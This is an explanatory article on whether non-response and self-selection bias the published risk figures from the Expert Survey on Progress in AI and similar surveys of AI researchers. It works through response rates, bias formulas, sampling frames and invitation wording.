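# Selection bias in surveys of machine-learning researchers about AI risk

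## What do these surveys report, and how can the choice to answer distort it?

Since the mid-2010s, several groups have surveyed machine-learning researchers about when artificial intelligence (AI) might match human workers, whether the results would be good or bad for humanity, and how likely a catastrophe is. The longest-running survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, fielded in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other teams have asked researchers similar questions. For example, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), some of whom had also worked on the first ESPAI, reported on a survey from late 2019 in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

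Most researchers invited to take these surveys do not respond. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 15% did. If researchers already worried about AI are more likely to respond, the published figures overstate how worried the field is, and readers cannot detect this from the figures alone.

The figures are widely used. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, the paper from the 2016 round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. Researchers still use the answers as a human reference point ten years later. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares them with the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the same question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares them with those of an audience at Harvard. AI Impacts itself values the survey because it holds that the results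 disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future). A few hundred worried researchers would be enough to disprove that, however they came to answer. Supporting the stronger and more common claim, that the typical researcher gives extinction or something like it at least a 5% chance, requires respondents who resemble the researchers who didn't answer.

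### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The ESPAI is an online questionnaire that AI Impacts emails to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and from 2023 on it has covered six venues. Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions, so the survey can cover many topics while taking each person only about 15 minutes.

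The survey has two kinds of question about catastrophe. In the first, used since 2016, respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts added the extinction questions, which drop the assumption about HLMI. The general version asks what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". A narrower version asks about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI, and another, new in 2023, adds a limit of 100 years.

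The 2016 figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the 2022 figures from *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022), and the 2023 figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main figures.

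| Round | Invited | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability, by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (3 May to 28 June) | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI (no extinction questions yet) |
| 2022 (12 June to 3 August) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% on the general extinction question; 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
| 2023 (5 to 24 October) | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on the general extinction question; 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome |
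| 2024 (December) | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom AI Impacts analysed 1,580 | 10% | 10% on the general extinction question |

The question about losing control of AI drew a higher median, 10%, in both 2022 and 2023. Logically it should draw a lower one, since it covers only some of the ways AI could cause the outcome. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be due to chance, because different people answered the two versions, or to the common tendency to find a specific story more plausible than a general one.

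The 2023 and 2024 response rates are calculated slightly differently. The 2023 rate excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed, while the 2024 rate counts every address. If every address is counted, the 2023 rate is 14% (2,778 of 20,066). AI Impacts also dropped 472 of the 2024 responses when it screened out people it had invited by mistake. The people who did not respond presumably include more who were invited by mistake, so the 2024 rate among authors who belonged on the list is uncertain. It still seems clear that the response rate has fallen since 2023.

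Answers varied widely around the median of 5%. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%, while 48% put it at 10% or more. The mean answer to the general extinction question in 2023 was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania quotes quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey and takes them as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts adds that respondents may put little of their probability on literal extinction, since some mention other disasters in their written comments.

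Between 2023 and 2024, the general median doubled while the response rate fell by roughly a third. Researchers may have changed their minds in those fourteen months, or a different group of them may have answered, and the figures in the table do not show which. The earlier rounds do not suggest a simple link between response rate and estimated risk either, since the response rate also slipped between 2022 and 2023 but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

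### Where a survey loses people

The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers draw the people they invite. In 2023 it consisted of authors who had a 2022 paper at one of the six venues and whose email addresses AI Impacts could find. Researchers whose employers do not let them publish are missing from that list, so they would be left out even if everyone invited responded.

Unit non-response means that someone invited to a survey does not take it at all. In 2023, non-respondents accounted for 15,681 of the 18,459 working addresses. Grace and colleagues count 492 people who opened the questionnaire but left without answering anything. The organisers do not treat them as respondents, so the 15,681 includes them.

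Item non-response, where a respondent skips a question or leaves before reaching it, is a smaller problem. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. In 2022, 73% finished. Only 149 people answered the general extinction question in 2022, and 1,321 did in 2023, mainly because the software showed it to a random subset of respondents. Readers sometimes mistake this random allocation for item non-response, but it makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

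Non-response bias is the difference between the respondents' answers and those the whole invited group would have given. If all 18,459 invited researchers had answered the general question in 2023 and their median had been 3%, the published 5% would have a bias of two percentage points. Doubling the number of respondents would shrink the random error, but it would not reduce the bias if the new respondents selected themselves in the same way as the first.

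The most likely source of such a bias here is self-selection, in which people decide whether to take part for reasons linked to their opinions on the subject. In AI Impacts' surveys, a handful of people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had been invited, and two of the twelve people who explained in 2024 why they were declining said that one motive was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. An extreme case outside the series is the Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend a public event. Their median answer to an adapted version of the general question was in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible causes of that gap, including a change in the wording and the more than two years between the surveys.

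Bias can also arise without self-selection based on views about AI risk. If professors are more likely than doctoral students to decline because they can't spare fifteen minutes, and the two groups view the risk differently, the average shifts.

### Two formulas for the bias

Suppose the organisers want the mean probability that all the invited researchers would give. Call it A. Let R be the mean among respondents, N the mean among non-respondents, and r the response rate as a fraction. The overall mean is a weighted average of the two groups:

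A = r × R + (1 − r) × N

Subtracting A from R gives the bias of the published figure:

bias = R − A = (1 − r) × (R − N)

The bias is the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the gap in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents. The bias is large only when both factors are large.

The other standard formula looks at individuals. Give every invited person a response propensity p, the probability that he or she would answer, and an opinion y. The average propensity, written p̄, is the response rate that the organisers can expect. A person with twice the propensity of a colleague counts, on average, for twice as much in the respondents' mean, and working this through gives approximately:

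bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / p̄

Cov(p, y) is the covariance of propensity and opinion, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. If they are unrelated, the covariance and the expected bias are both zero.

In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 researchers, 250 are worried and put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, while the other 750 put it at 5%. The mean across all 1,000 is 10%. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others respond, each group supplies 75 answers. The response rate is then 15%, and the respondents' mean estimate is also 15%, which is five percentage points too high.

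The 850 non-respondents are 175 worried researchers and 675 others, with a mean of about 9.1%. The gap between respondents and non-respondents is about 5.9 points, and 0.85 × 5.9 gives 5. To calculate the covariance, we multiply each group's distance from the average propensity by its distance from the average opinion, weight the product by the group's share of the sample, and add the results. The worried researchers are 0.15 above the average propensity and 15 points above the average opinion, while the others are 0.05 and 5 points below. The covariance is 0.25 × 0.15 × 15 + 0.75 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.75, and dividing it by the average propensity of 0.15 gives 5 again.

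If both groups instead responded at 15%, the bias would disappear, even though the overall response rate would be the same. But at that rate, all 150 respondents could come from the 250 worried researchers, and the survey would then report 25% instead of 10%. If 70% responded, the mean could not exceed about 12%, even if all 250 worried researchers were among the 700 respondents. A low response rate therefore makes a large bias possible, but we can't tell from the rate alone how large the bias is.

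Statisticians can put limits on a bias in this way without knowing anything about the non-respondents, but the limits are usually too wide to be useful. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of non-response in the 1980 General Social Survey, an American household survey, works through a case with 25% non-response. If half of the respondents have a trait, the true share could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. With 85% non-response, the range would be 7.5% to 92.5%.

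The sign of the covariance is also uncertain. Most critics of the ESPAI suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond, which would make the bias positive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the opposite concern, that such surveys over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If those optimists also see less risk, the published risk figures are too low. In the paper on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues feared that people with strong views of either kind would be most likely to respond. In that case, the opposing effects on the mean would partly cancel, but the survey would exaggerate how divided the field is.

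Both formulas apply to means and to shares, such as the proportion of researchers who give a risk of at least 10%. The ESPAI's headline figures are medians, which respond differently to bias. In the invented example, the true median is 5%, and the respondents' median stays at 5% as long as worried researchers make up less than half of those who answer. If they are three times as likely to respond as their colleagues, they make up exactly half, and if they are any more likely than that, the median jumps to 25%. Real estimates take more than two values, so a real median would shift less abruptly, but it can also stay the same under a moderate bias that noticeably changes the mean.

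### What response rate is good enough?

In a 2006 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Robert Groves brought together studies that had estimated non-response bias and found that it was often present, so a survey team cannot assume it is absent. But the response rate is a weak guide to this bias. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) calls non-response rates poor indicators of the error in a survey's estimates, even though the profession and the public have learned to treat them as a mark of quality.

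Trying to get more responses doesn't reliably help either. The US National Academies reviewed the research in 2013 and found no proof that efforts to raise response rates automatically reduce bias. It said that extraordinary efforts with a reluctant population may even increase bias in some estimates. Suppose that, in the invented survey, reminders reach only worried researchers who had meant to answer but forgot, and raise the response rate among all worried researchers from 30% to 50%. The overall response rate rises from 15% to 20%, but the bias grows from 5 points to 7.5.

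AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate mainly by comparing it with those of other surveys. It relies on a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys and lower rates for longer invitation lists. For lists above 20,000 people, the expected rate was about 10%, and AI Impacts had written to 20,066 addresses. It also points to a later survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, similar in size and recruitment, in which 4% responded. Participation was higher than the ESPAI's in one other survey of the field and lower in another. By Grace and colleagues' counts, about 20% took part in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues (524 of 2,652), and about 5% of the target population took part in a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics (327 of 6,323).

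On this evidence, 15% is an ordinary response rate for such a survey, perhaps a good one. But the Hamilton benchmark is weak evidence. It comes from a twenty-year-old white paper for the survey industry, and list length cannot explain why the ESPAI's response rate fell from 14% to 10% between two rounds with lists of almost the same length.

Critics apply a much stricter rule of thumb, that any response rate below about 70% is cause for concern. All four ESPAI rounds fall far below that, and at least half of the surveys in Hamilton's collection and every other survey of AI researchers mentioned above would also fail. The rule is partly reasonable, since the worst-case error is tolerable at a 70% response rate but not at 15%. But it addresses only the worst case, and the studies that Groves and others reviewed give little reason to think that bias grows in proportion to how far a survey's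 response rate falls below 70%. The comparison with Hamilton's surveys has the opposite weakness of being too reassuring. Low response rates in other surveys don't make any of them representative, and the invented survey had a five-point error despite a normal response rate.

For official statistics, the US Office of Management and Budget has a more useful rule, described in *Tests for evaluating nonresponse bias in surveys*. It requires an analysis of non-response bias when response rates are low or something else suggests a problem. The analysis typically needs either an outside source with the correct answer or detailed information about everyone on the sampling frame, so that the survey team can compare respondents with non-respondents. No such outside source exists for researchers' opinions about extinction. AI Impacts can find out where the 15,681 non-respondents to its 2023 survey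 are employed and how often they are cited, but it has to infer what they think about AI risk.

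## Who is invited, and who is missing from the list?

AI Impacts can look up the people who did not respond because it knows whom it invited. It emails each author individually, and in 2023 the emails contained a private link, so the survey was not open to people who had only heard about it.

Other ways of finding respondents let people's opinions influence who hears about a survey. When organisers post an open link, enthusiastic respondents can pass it on to friends who share their interests. In the invented survey from the previous section, 75 worried researchers and 75 others responded, and their mean estimate was 15%. If each worried respondent had sent the link to one equally worried colleague outside the original 1,000, and all of these colleagues had answered, the mean would have risen to about 18%. The organisers also couldn't have calculated a response rate, because they wouldn't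 have known how many people saw the link.

A poll at an event has a more definite audience, but its members chose to attend, as the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did. When organisers pick a panel of experts, the result depends on whom they regard as an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's earlier answers in between. Of its 272 panellists, 98.9% had at least two years of professional experience in AI risk. That experience makes sense for a study that ranks risks, but the panel can't show how worried AI researchers in general are, since few people spend years working on a risk they consider negligible.

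AI Impacts invites researchers who published at chosen venues, an approach it prefers to "less transparent judgments of expertise or organic spread". Anyone can check who published at a venue, and these researchers receive the same email whether or not they are interested in AI risk. However, this only removes selection in which of them hear about the survey. Recipients still decide whether to answer, the organisers decide which venues count, and researchers or their employers decide whether to publish there.

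### The 2023 list

In 2023, AI Impacts started from six venues. Three are the leading machine-learning conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Two are broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, which AI Impacts describes as often considered "tier 1.5". The last is the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), the only journal because most machine-learning research appears at conferences.

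Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 papers at these venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people (92%) by searching the papers themselves, other AI publications and other sources. They sent an announcement to all of these addresses in early October, followed by the invitation, but 1,607 addresses bounced or failed. The 15% response rate excludes everyone without a working address, and the respondents make up only about 13% of the authors on the original list.

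Roughly 3,300 authors, or 15% of the names, never received an invitation because the team found no address for them or the address failed. The first formula for non-response bias also applies here if these authors are treated as the non-respondents. With 15% missing, the mean opinions of the authors who could be reached and those who could not would have to differ by about 6.5 points to produce a bias of one percentage point.

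It isn't clear which way such a gap would go, because nobody has surveyed the unreachable authors. University and company addresses often stop working when people leave, so this group probably includes many recent graduates and people who have changed jobs, including some who moved from academia to industry. The median estimate for extinction was 5% among 2023 respondents in both industry and academia, so having more of either group among the unreachable authors would probably not change the overall median.

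The list was also somewhat out of date. It left out researchers who first published at one of these venues in 2023 and included people who had published in 2022 but since left the field. This could matter more than usual for a survey in October 2023, because ChatGPT had drawn a great deal of attention to AI over the previous year. If newcomers had entered the field with different views about its risks, the survey would have missed them.

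### From two venues to six

The 2022 list was much shorter, covering only authors with 2021 papers at NeurIPS or ICML. AI Impacts wrote to a random half of them because it was splitting the addresses with another survey. Like the random allocation of questions, halving the list at random adds noise but no bias. The four venues added in 2023 are a bigger concern, because if their authors think differently about AI, a change in the results between 2022 and 2023 may only reflect the change in who was asked.

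Grace and colleagues checked for this by looking at where the 2023 participants had published. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,895 (58%) had a paper at NeurIPS or ICML. They report that this group had very similar opinions to the full sample. Because the group makes up most of the full sample, the comparison understates any difference between it and the other 42%. If the two groups' means differed by ten points, the NeurIPS and ICML group's mean would differ from the full sample's by only about four.

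A table in the paper's appendix is more informative because it compares the two original conferences with the four added venues. For each of 38 milestones, it gives the difference between the groups in the year by which the milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible. The difference is less than seven months for 35 of the milestones and about three months for HLMI. The largest difference, for the full automation of all occupations, is 6.3 years, which is small compared with a forecast 93 years away.

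These are all questions about dates, and the table has no comparison of answers about risk. Two researchers can agree on when machines will outperform people and still disagree completely about whether this would be a disaster. The best evidence on risk is indirect, and comes from comparing the 2022 and 2023 results, which Grace and colleagues list side by side in the preprint of the same paper:

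| Question | 2022 (two venues) | 2023 (six venues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |

If authors at the added venues had been far more or far less worried than those at NeurIPS and ICML, these figures would probably have moved. The added authors may have been less worried while the whole field grew more worried, so that the two changes cancelled out, but this would be quite a coincidence on both questions. The evidence is weaker for the question about an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI, where the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the two rounds. The added venues could account for some of that fall. Comparing the 2023 answers to the risk questions by venue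 would be a better test, because those answers all come from the same month.

### The mistaken invitations of 2024

In 2024 the list included people who did not belong on it, so AI Impacts had to remove 472 of the 2,052 responses. AI Impacts describes the remaining 1,580 respondents as researchers who had published at top AI venues.

Removing the 472 respondents invited by mistake was right, since a survey of authors should not include other people's answers. It also means the mistake cannot explain why the median on the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%. But it makes the response rate hard to calculate. Dividing 1,580 by the 19,874 invitations gives 8%, which is too low because the denominator still includes the people invited by mistake. The denominator should exclude all of them, including those who ignored the email, but any estimate of their number depends on how readily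 they responded compared with the real authors.

If people invited by mistake responded at the same rate as the real authors, they made up 23% of the list, the same as their share of the responses. That would be about 4,570 people, and the response rate among the real authors would be 1,580 out of 15,300, or 10.3%. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Compared with real authors, people invited by mistake were | Number invited by mistake | Response rate of real authors |
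|---|---|---|
| half as likely to respond | about 7,430 | 12.7% |
| equally likely to respond | about 4,570 | 10.3% |
| twice as likely to respond | about 2,580 | 9.1% |

People who hadn't published at these venues would plausibly be less interested in a survey of authors, which would put the real rate above 10%. But people who rarely get such invitations may be more willing to accept one. The response rate probably did fall, because more than two-fifths of the 2024 list would have to have been wrong for the rate to match the 14% of 2023 (which also counts every address). AI Impacts could narrow this down by randomly sampling a few hundred of the 17,822 people who did not respond and looking up how many had a paper at one of the venues.

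### Authors and experts

Even if everyone on the list had answered, the result would describe only the people on the list. Any difference between those people and "AI experts" is a coverage problem, separate from non-response, and a higher response rate would not fix it. The title of the 2023 paper accurately refers to "AI Authors", but the paper also concludes that a majority of AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. That conclusion relies on authors at six venues representing the field well.

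The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objects that the list leaves out the field's main ethics conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). People who publish there study how AI harms society, so it is odd to leave them out of a survey about AI's effects on humanity. Many ethics researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harms that are already happening. One reason people gave AI Impacts for declining the 2024 survey was that "long-term" risks get attention at the expense of "systemic problems". Adding the two conferences might therefore lower the risk figures, but this is a guess, because ethics conferences also attract people who worry about long-term risks, and the ESPAI has no data on their authors as a group.

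Including the ethics conferences would have changed the headline figures little unless they added a very large number of people. If they had increased the number of respondents in 2023 by 5%, and every new respondent had put the risk at zero, the mean on the general extinction question would have fallen from 16.2% to 15.4%. The median would have moved down to what is now the 47.5th percentile. AI Impacts calculated, for a different purpose, that even the 45th percentile of the three extinction questions combined is 5%. Mitchell's objection is a good reason not to describe the survey as the view of everyone who studies AI, but leaving out the ethics conferences probably didn't produce the 5% median.

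Researchers at frontier companies, the firms that build the most advanced AI systems, are probably also under-represented, because their employers publish less of their work. The direction of the effect on the risk figures is harder to guess. People who work on the most capable systems may expect faster progress and therefore see more danger. But someone who thought such systems were likely to end in catastrophe might not take the job, and those who do have financial reasons to believe things will go well.

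The ESPAI's comparison of industry and academia doesn't resolve this. The two groups gave the same median on extinction, but "industry" includes every kind of company, so frontier staff could hold quite different views without affecting the industry median. Some evidence comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could set off explosive growth by automating AI research. Twenty of the 25 named this kind of automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

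If that difference holds more widely, inviting more frontier staff would probably make the survey's forecasts of AI milestones earlier. It might also raise the risk figures, but people who expect explosive growth do not necessarily expect a catastrophe, and we cannot tell from 25 interviews how common either opinion is. Hand-picking experts does not necessarily bring in many frontier staff either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, only 9 of the 227 panellists with a recorded type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

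A further objection is that the list is full of junior people. AI Impacts invites every author of a paper whom it can reach, and the list gives a doctoral student with one co-authored paper the same weight as a professor with twenty. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in his or her area of AI for five years. If experience makes researchers calmer about AI, a list like this overstates the concern of the people most readers would think of as experts. Grace and colleagues tested this by calculating, for several groups, the share who gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI:

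| Respondents | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Highly cited researchers answer much like everyone else. Concern does seem to decline with time in the field. Among people with at least twenty years' experience, slightly fewer than half give 5% or more, so their median is just below the headline figure. The table does not give group sizes, but a similar breakdown of the HLMI dates by time in the field covers only 208 people. In a group of 50, the margin of error on such percentages is about plus or minus 14 points, so the decline could be due to chance. If it is real, the objection is correct about the direction, but a list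 restricted to veterans would still have produced a median close to 5%.

Seniority may not be the right test of expertise. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will affect how AI develops. A professor with thirty years in machine learning has no more practice than a doctoral student at estimating the probability of something that has never happened.

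## Does a vague description of the topic keep worried researchers from selecting themselves?

AI Impacts emails everyone on its list, and the email's description of the topic can affect who answers. An invitation to a survey about human extinction would appeal most to people who already worry about it. AI Impacts therefore leaves risk out of the invitation, and in 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress". This probably helps, but the emails also contain names and links that let a curious recipient work out that the survey covers risk, and AI Impacts has not published a test of how much the wording affects who responds.

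### Why the announced topic matters

Survey researchers regard an interesting topic as one of the main reasons people take part. Keusch, in *The role of topic interest and topic salience*, cites a German study in which 92% of 2,000 respondents called it an important or very important reason. That study left out people who declined to answer, and respondents may misjudge their own motives. Keusch also cites a 1997 study by Tuten that is closer to the ESPAI's situation. In that study, recipients' interest in the topic named in an email's subject line strongly influenced whether they opened the message or deleted it unread.

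Groves, Singer and Corning (2000), in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation*, explain such effects with two ideas. Leverage is how much a feature of the survey, such as its topic or a payment, matters to a person's decision to take part. Salience is how prominent the request makes that feature. A survey about AI risk might strongly attract a researcher who fears AI and put off a colleague who finds talk of extinction silly, but neither reaction can affect the decision if the email gives no hint of the topic. They expect serious non-response error when people who differ in how a feature affects them also differ in their answers to the survey's main questions. This relationship is the covariance in the second formula for non-response bias.

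Suppose that in the invented survey of 250 worried researchers and 750 others, where the true mean is 10%, everyone is equally likely to answer an email that gives no hint of risk. Suppose also that naming the risk makes the worried researchers more likely to answer and the others less likely.

| What the email reveals | Worried researchers who respond | Others who respond | Overall response rate | Mean estimate |
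|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint of risk | 15% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| A partial hint | 22.5% | 12.5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Risk named openly | 30% | 10% | 15% | 15% |

Hinting at the topic produces half the bias of announcing it openly. The overall response rate is the same in every row, so the organisers could not detect the difference in bias by counting replies.

Groves, Singer and Corning illustrated the theory with money, finding that a cash incentive had less effect on people who were likely to take part anyway because they were involved in their community. Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, designed an experiment on topics, with five survey topics, two incentive conditions and samples from five populations with known attributes related to the topics. Teachers, for example, would probably care about a survey on schools. The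 researchers set out to test whether interested people cooperate more readily, whether money narrows that gap, and whether the gap distorts the survey's main results. The known attributes make this test possible because they tell the researchers something about the people who refuse as well as those who answer. Groves, Couper and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias*, followed this with experiments designed to create the bias.

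A vague description does not entirely remove the effect of interest, since "the future of AI progress" interests some researchers more than others. It might attract people who enjoy forecasting, or who expect AI to advance quickly. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to when HLMI might arrive, and only 7.6% answered "a great deal". So most respondents were not forecasting enthusiasts, although enthusiasts could still be over-represented if they are even rarer among the people who didn't answer.

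### What the invitation gives away

The 2023 emails described the survey as a short questionnaire about AI's future. Grace and colleagues kept the description vague "to avoid participation bias", but they acknowledge that the emails included some of their names, three affiliations (the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the University of Bonn) and links to earlier rounds. Recipients who recognised the survey or looked into it could find out what it was about.

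AI Impacts has more evidence about names and affiliations than about any other cue. In 2022 Katja Grace varied the logos and affiliations on invitations, using combinations of Oxford, AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute (a former Oxford research centre on existential risk) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction, or none of them. According to AI Impacts, every combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9%, before repeated reminders raised the figure to about 17%. The affiliations made more difference, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, while Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly, and Grace attributes this to chance.

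Grace warns that this "was not a careful scientific experiment". She was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising. She thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had made people notably more willing to take part. That is plausible if the effect was large, but she could easily have missed a moderate one in such small batches. In a batch of 200 invitations, for example, the margin of error on a response rate of 8.5% would be about four percentage points.

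A more serious problem is that the trials counted replies without comparing respondents' opinions. A MIRI logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptics without changing the 8–9% response rate, just as the rate stays at 15% in every row of the table above. Comparing the risk estimates of respondents who were shown different logos would be more useful, even if the groups were too small to give a conclusive result.

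Some further evidence suggests that the results aren't due to respondents recognising the organisers. AI Impacts notes that in 2016, when it was almost unknown and MIRI was much less famous, the response rate was higher than in 2023 and the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was the same 5%. The mean went from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022 and back to 9% in 2023, so it did not rise steadily as the organisation became better known. Grace also expects people who studied in the United States to recognise the organisers more often than people who studied in Asia. If recognition were inflating the risk figures, the American figures should be higher. But the median on the extinction questions was 10% among researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia and 5% among those who did them in North America. The two groups may differ for many other reasons, so this is only weak evidence against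 a large effect.

Few respondents mention knowing the organisers. In 2024, four people used the name "Katja" in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. Nobody asked respondents whether they recognised the team, so the number who did could be higher than four.

The links are a bigger weakness than AI Impacts acknowledges. The 2023 email linked to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is about dates and does not mention extinction, and to a web page with the 2022 results. Grace says the second page is not a particularly compelling read and, on extinction, "doesn't get to it for a while". Readers do have to scroll past the background and methods, but the second point in the summary of results is that the median respondent gives a 5% chance to an outcome that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Further down are a section headed "Existential risk" and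 a list of press articles that cite the survey, including the *New York Times* piece "A.I. Is Being Built by People Who Think It Might Destroy Us". The page also provides the full list of questions, most of which AI Impacts reused in 2023. Anyone who spent two minutes on the page would expect the new survey to ask about extinction.

How much this matters depends on how many recipients followed a link before deciding. Most people probably don't research a 16-minute survey before taking it, but those who do may well have strong opinions about this kind of work. AI Impacts could have recorded clicks on the links and compared the answers of people who clicked with those of people who didn't. A simpler remedy would be to link only to the 2016 abstract.

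### Press coverage and repeat invitations

Some researchers don't need a link to identify the topic, because they already know the survey from the news or have taken it before. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote again to everyone who had completed the 2016 round or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, to see how their opinions had changed. This part of the sample had already answered similar questions, so they could largely tell what the survey was about despite the vague wording.

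At most 1,090 of the people invited in 2023, or 6%, had taken an earlier ESPAI. The real number was surely lower, because many earlier respondents would not have had a 2022 paper at one of the six venues used to select invitees. AI Impacts similarly argues that moving from two venues to six reduced the share of invitees who might have seen the survey before, yet the answers on extinction barely changed.

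The argument is much weaker for 2024. The number of 2023 respondents was equal to 14% of the 2024 list, and thousands more people had received the invitation and reminders without taking part. The results had also been in the news. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from early January 2024 as all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A researcher invited again by the same organisation in December 2024 was more likely than in any earlier round to know that the survey would ask about extinction.

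Recognition of the survey is one possible explanation for the lower response rate and higher median in 2024. Sceptics who had seen the headlines may have stopped answering, and worried researchers may have become keener to answer. But publicity could also have drawn in sceptics who wanted to correct the record. AI Impacts could test this by comparing the 2024 respondents who had been on the 2023 list with those invited for the first time. If the median had risen only in the first group, recognition would be a likely cause. If it had risen equally in both, a real change of opinion would be more likely, although the newcomers could have seen the headlines too.

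### Researchers who recognise the survey and decline

The figures can be inflated because worried researchers respond more often or because sceptical ones stay away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came, "as in previous years", from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". One of his objections was that some questions require respondents to assume that someone will eventually build HLMI. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because he thought the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Someone who regrets taking part seems unlikely to answer the next round. If sceptics tend to drop out after one round and worried researchers tend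 to return, the bias would grow with each round.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people who wanted to explain why they were declining. Two of the twelve who used it gave reasons related to their opinions. One expected the research to fuel campaigns to slow down AI, and the other expected it to draw attention away from systemic problems. Both reasons seem more likely among researchers who are not very worried about extinction, so refusals like these would raise the published risk figures. Two cases are too few to show how common such refusals are.

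AI Impacts takes this as a hint that opinion could account for about 10% of non-respondents, though Grace doubts that the share is so high and argues that the effect would be small in any case. The arithmetic supports her second point. Suppose that 10% of the 15,681 non-respondents in 2023 refused because of their opinions, that all of them would have put the risk of extinction at zero, and that the other non-respondents would have answered as the respondents did. The mean for everyone invited would then have been 14.8% instead of the published 16.2%. The median would have fallen to the respondents' 45th percentile, which is still 5% when the three extinction questions are combined.

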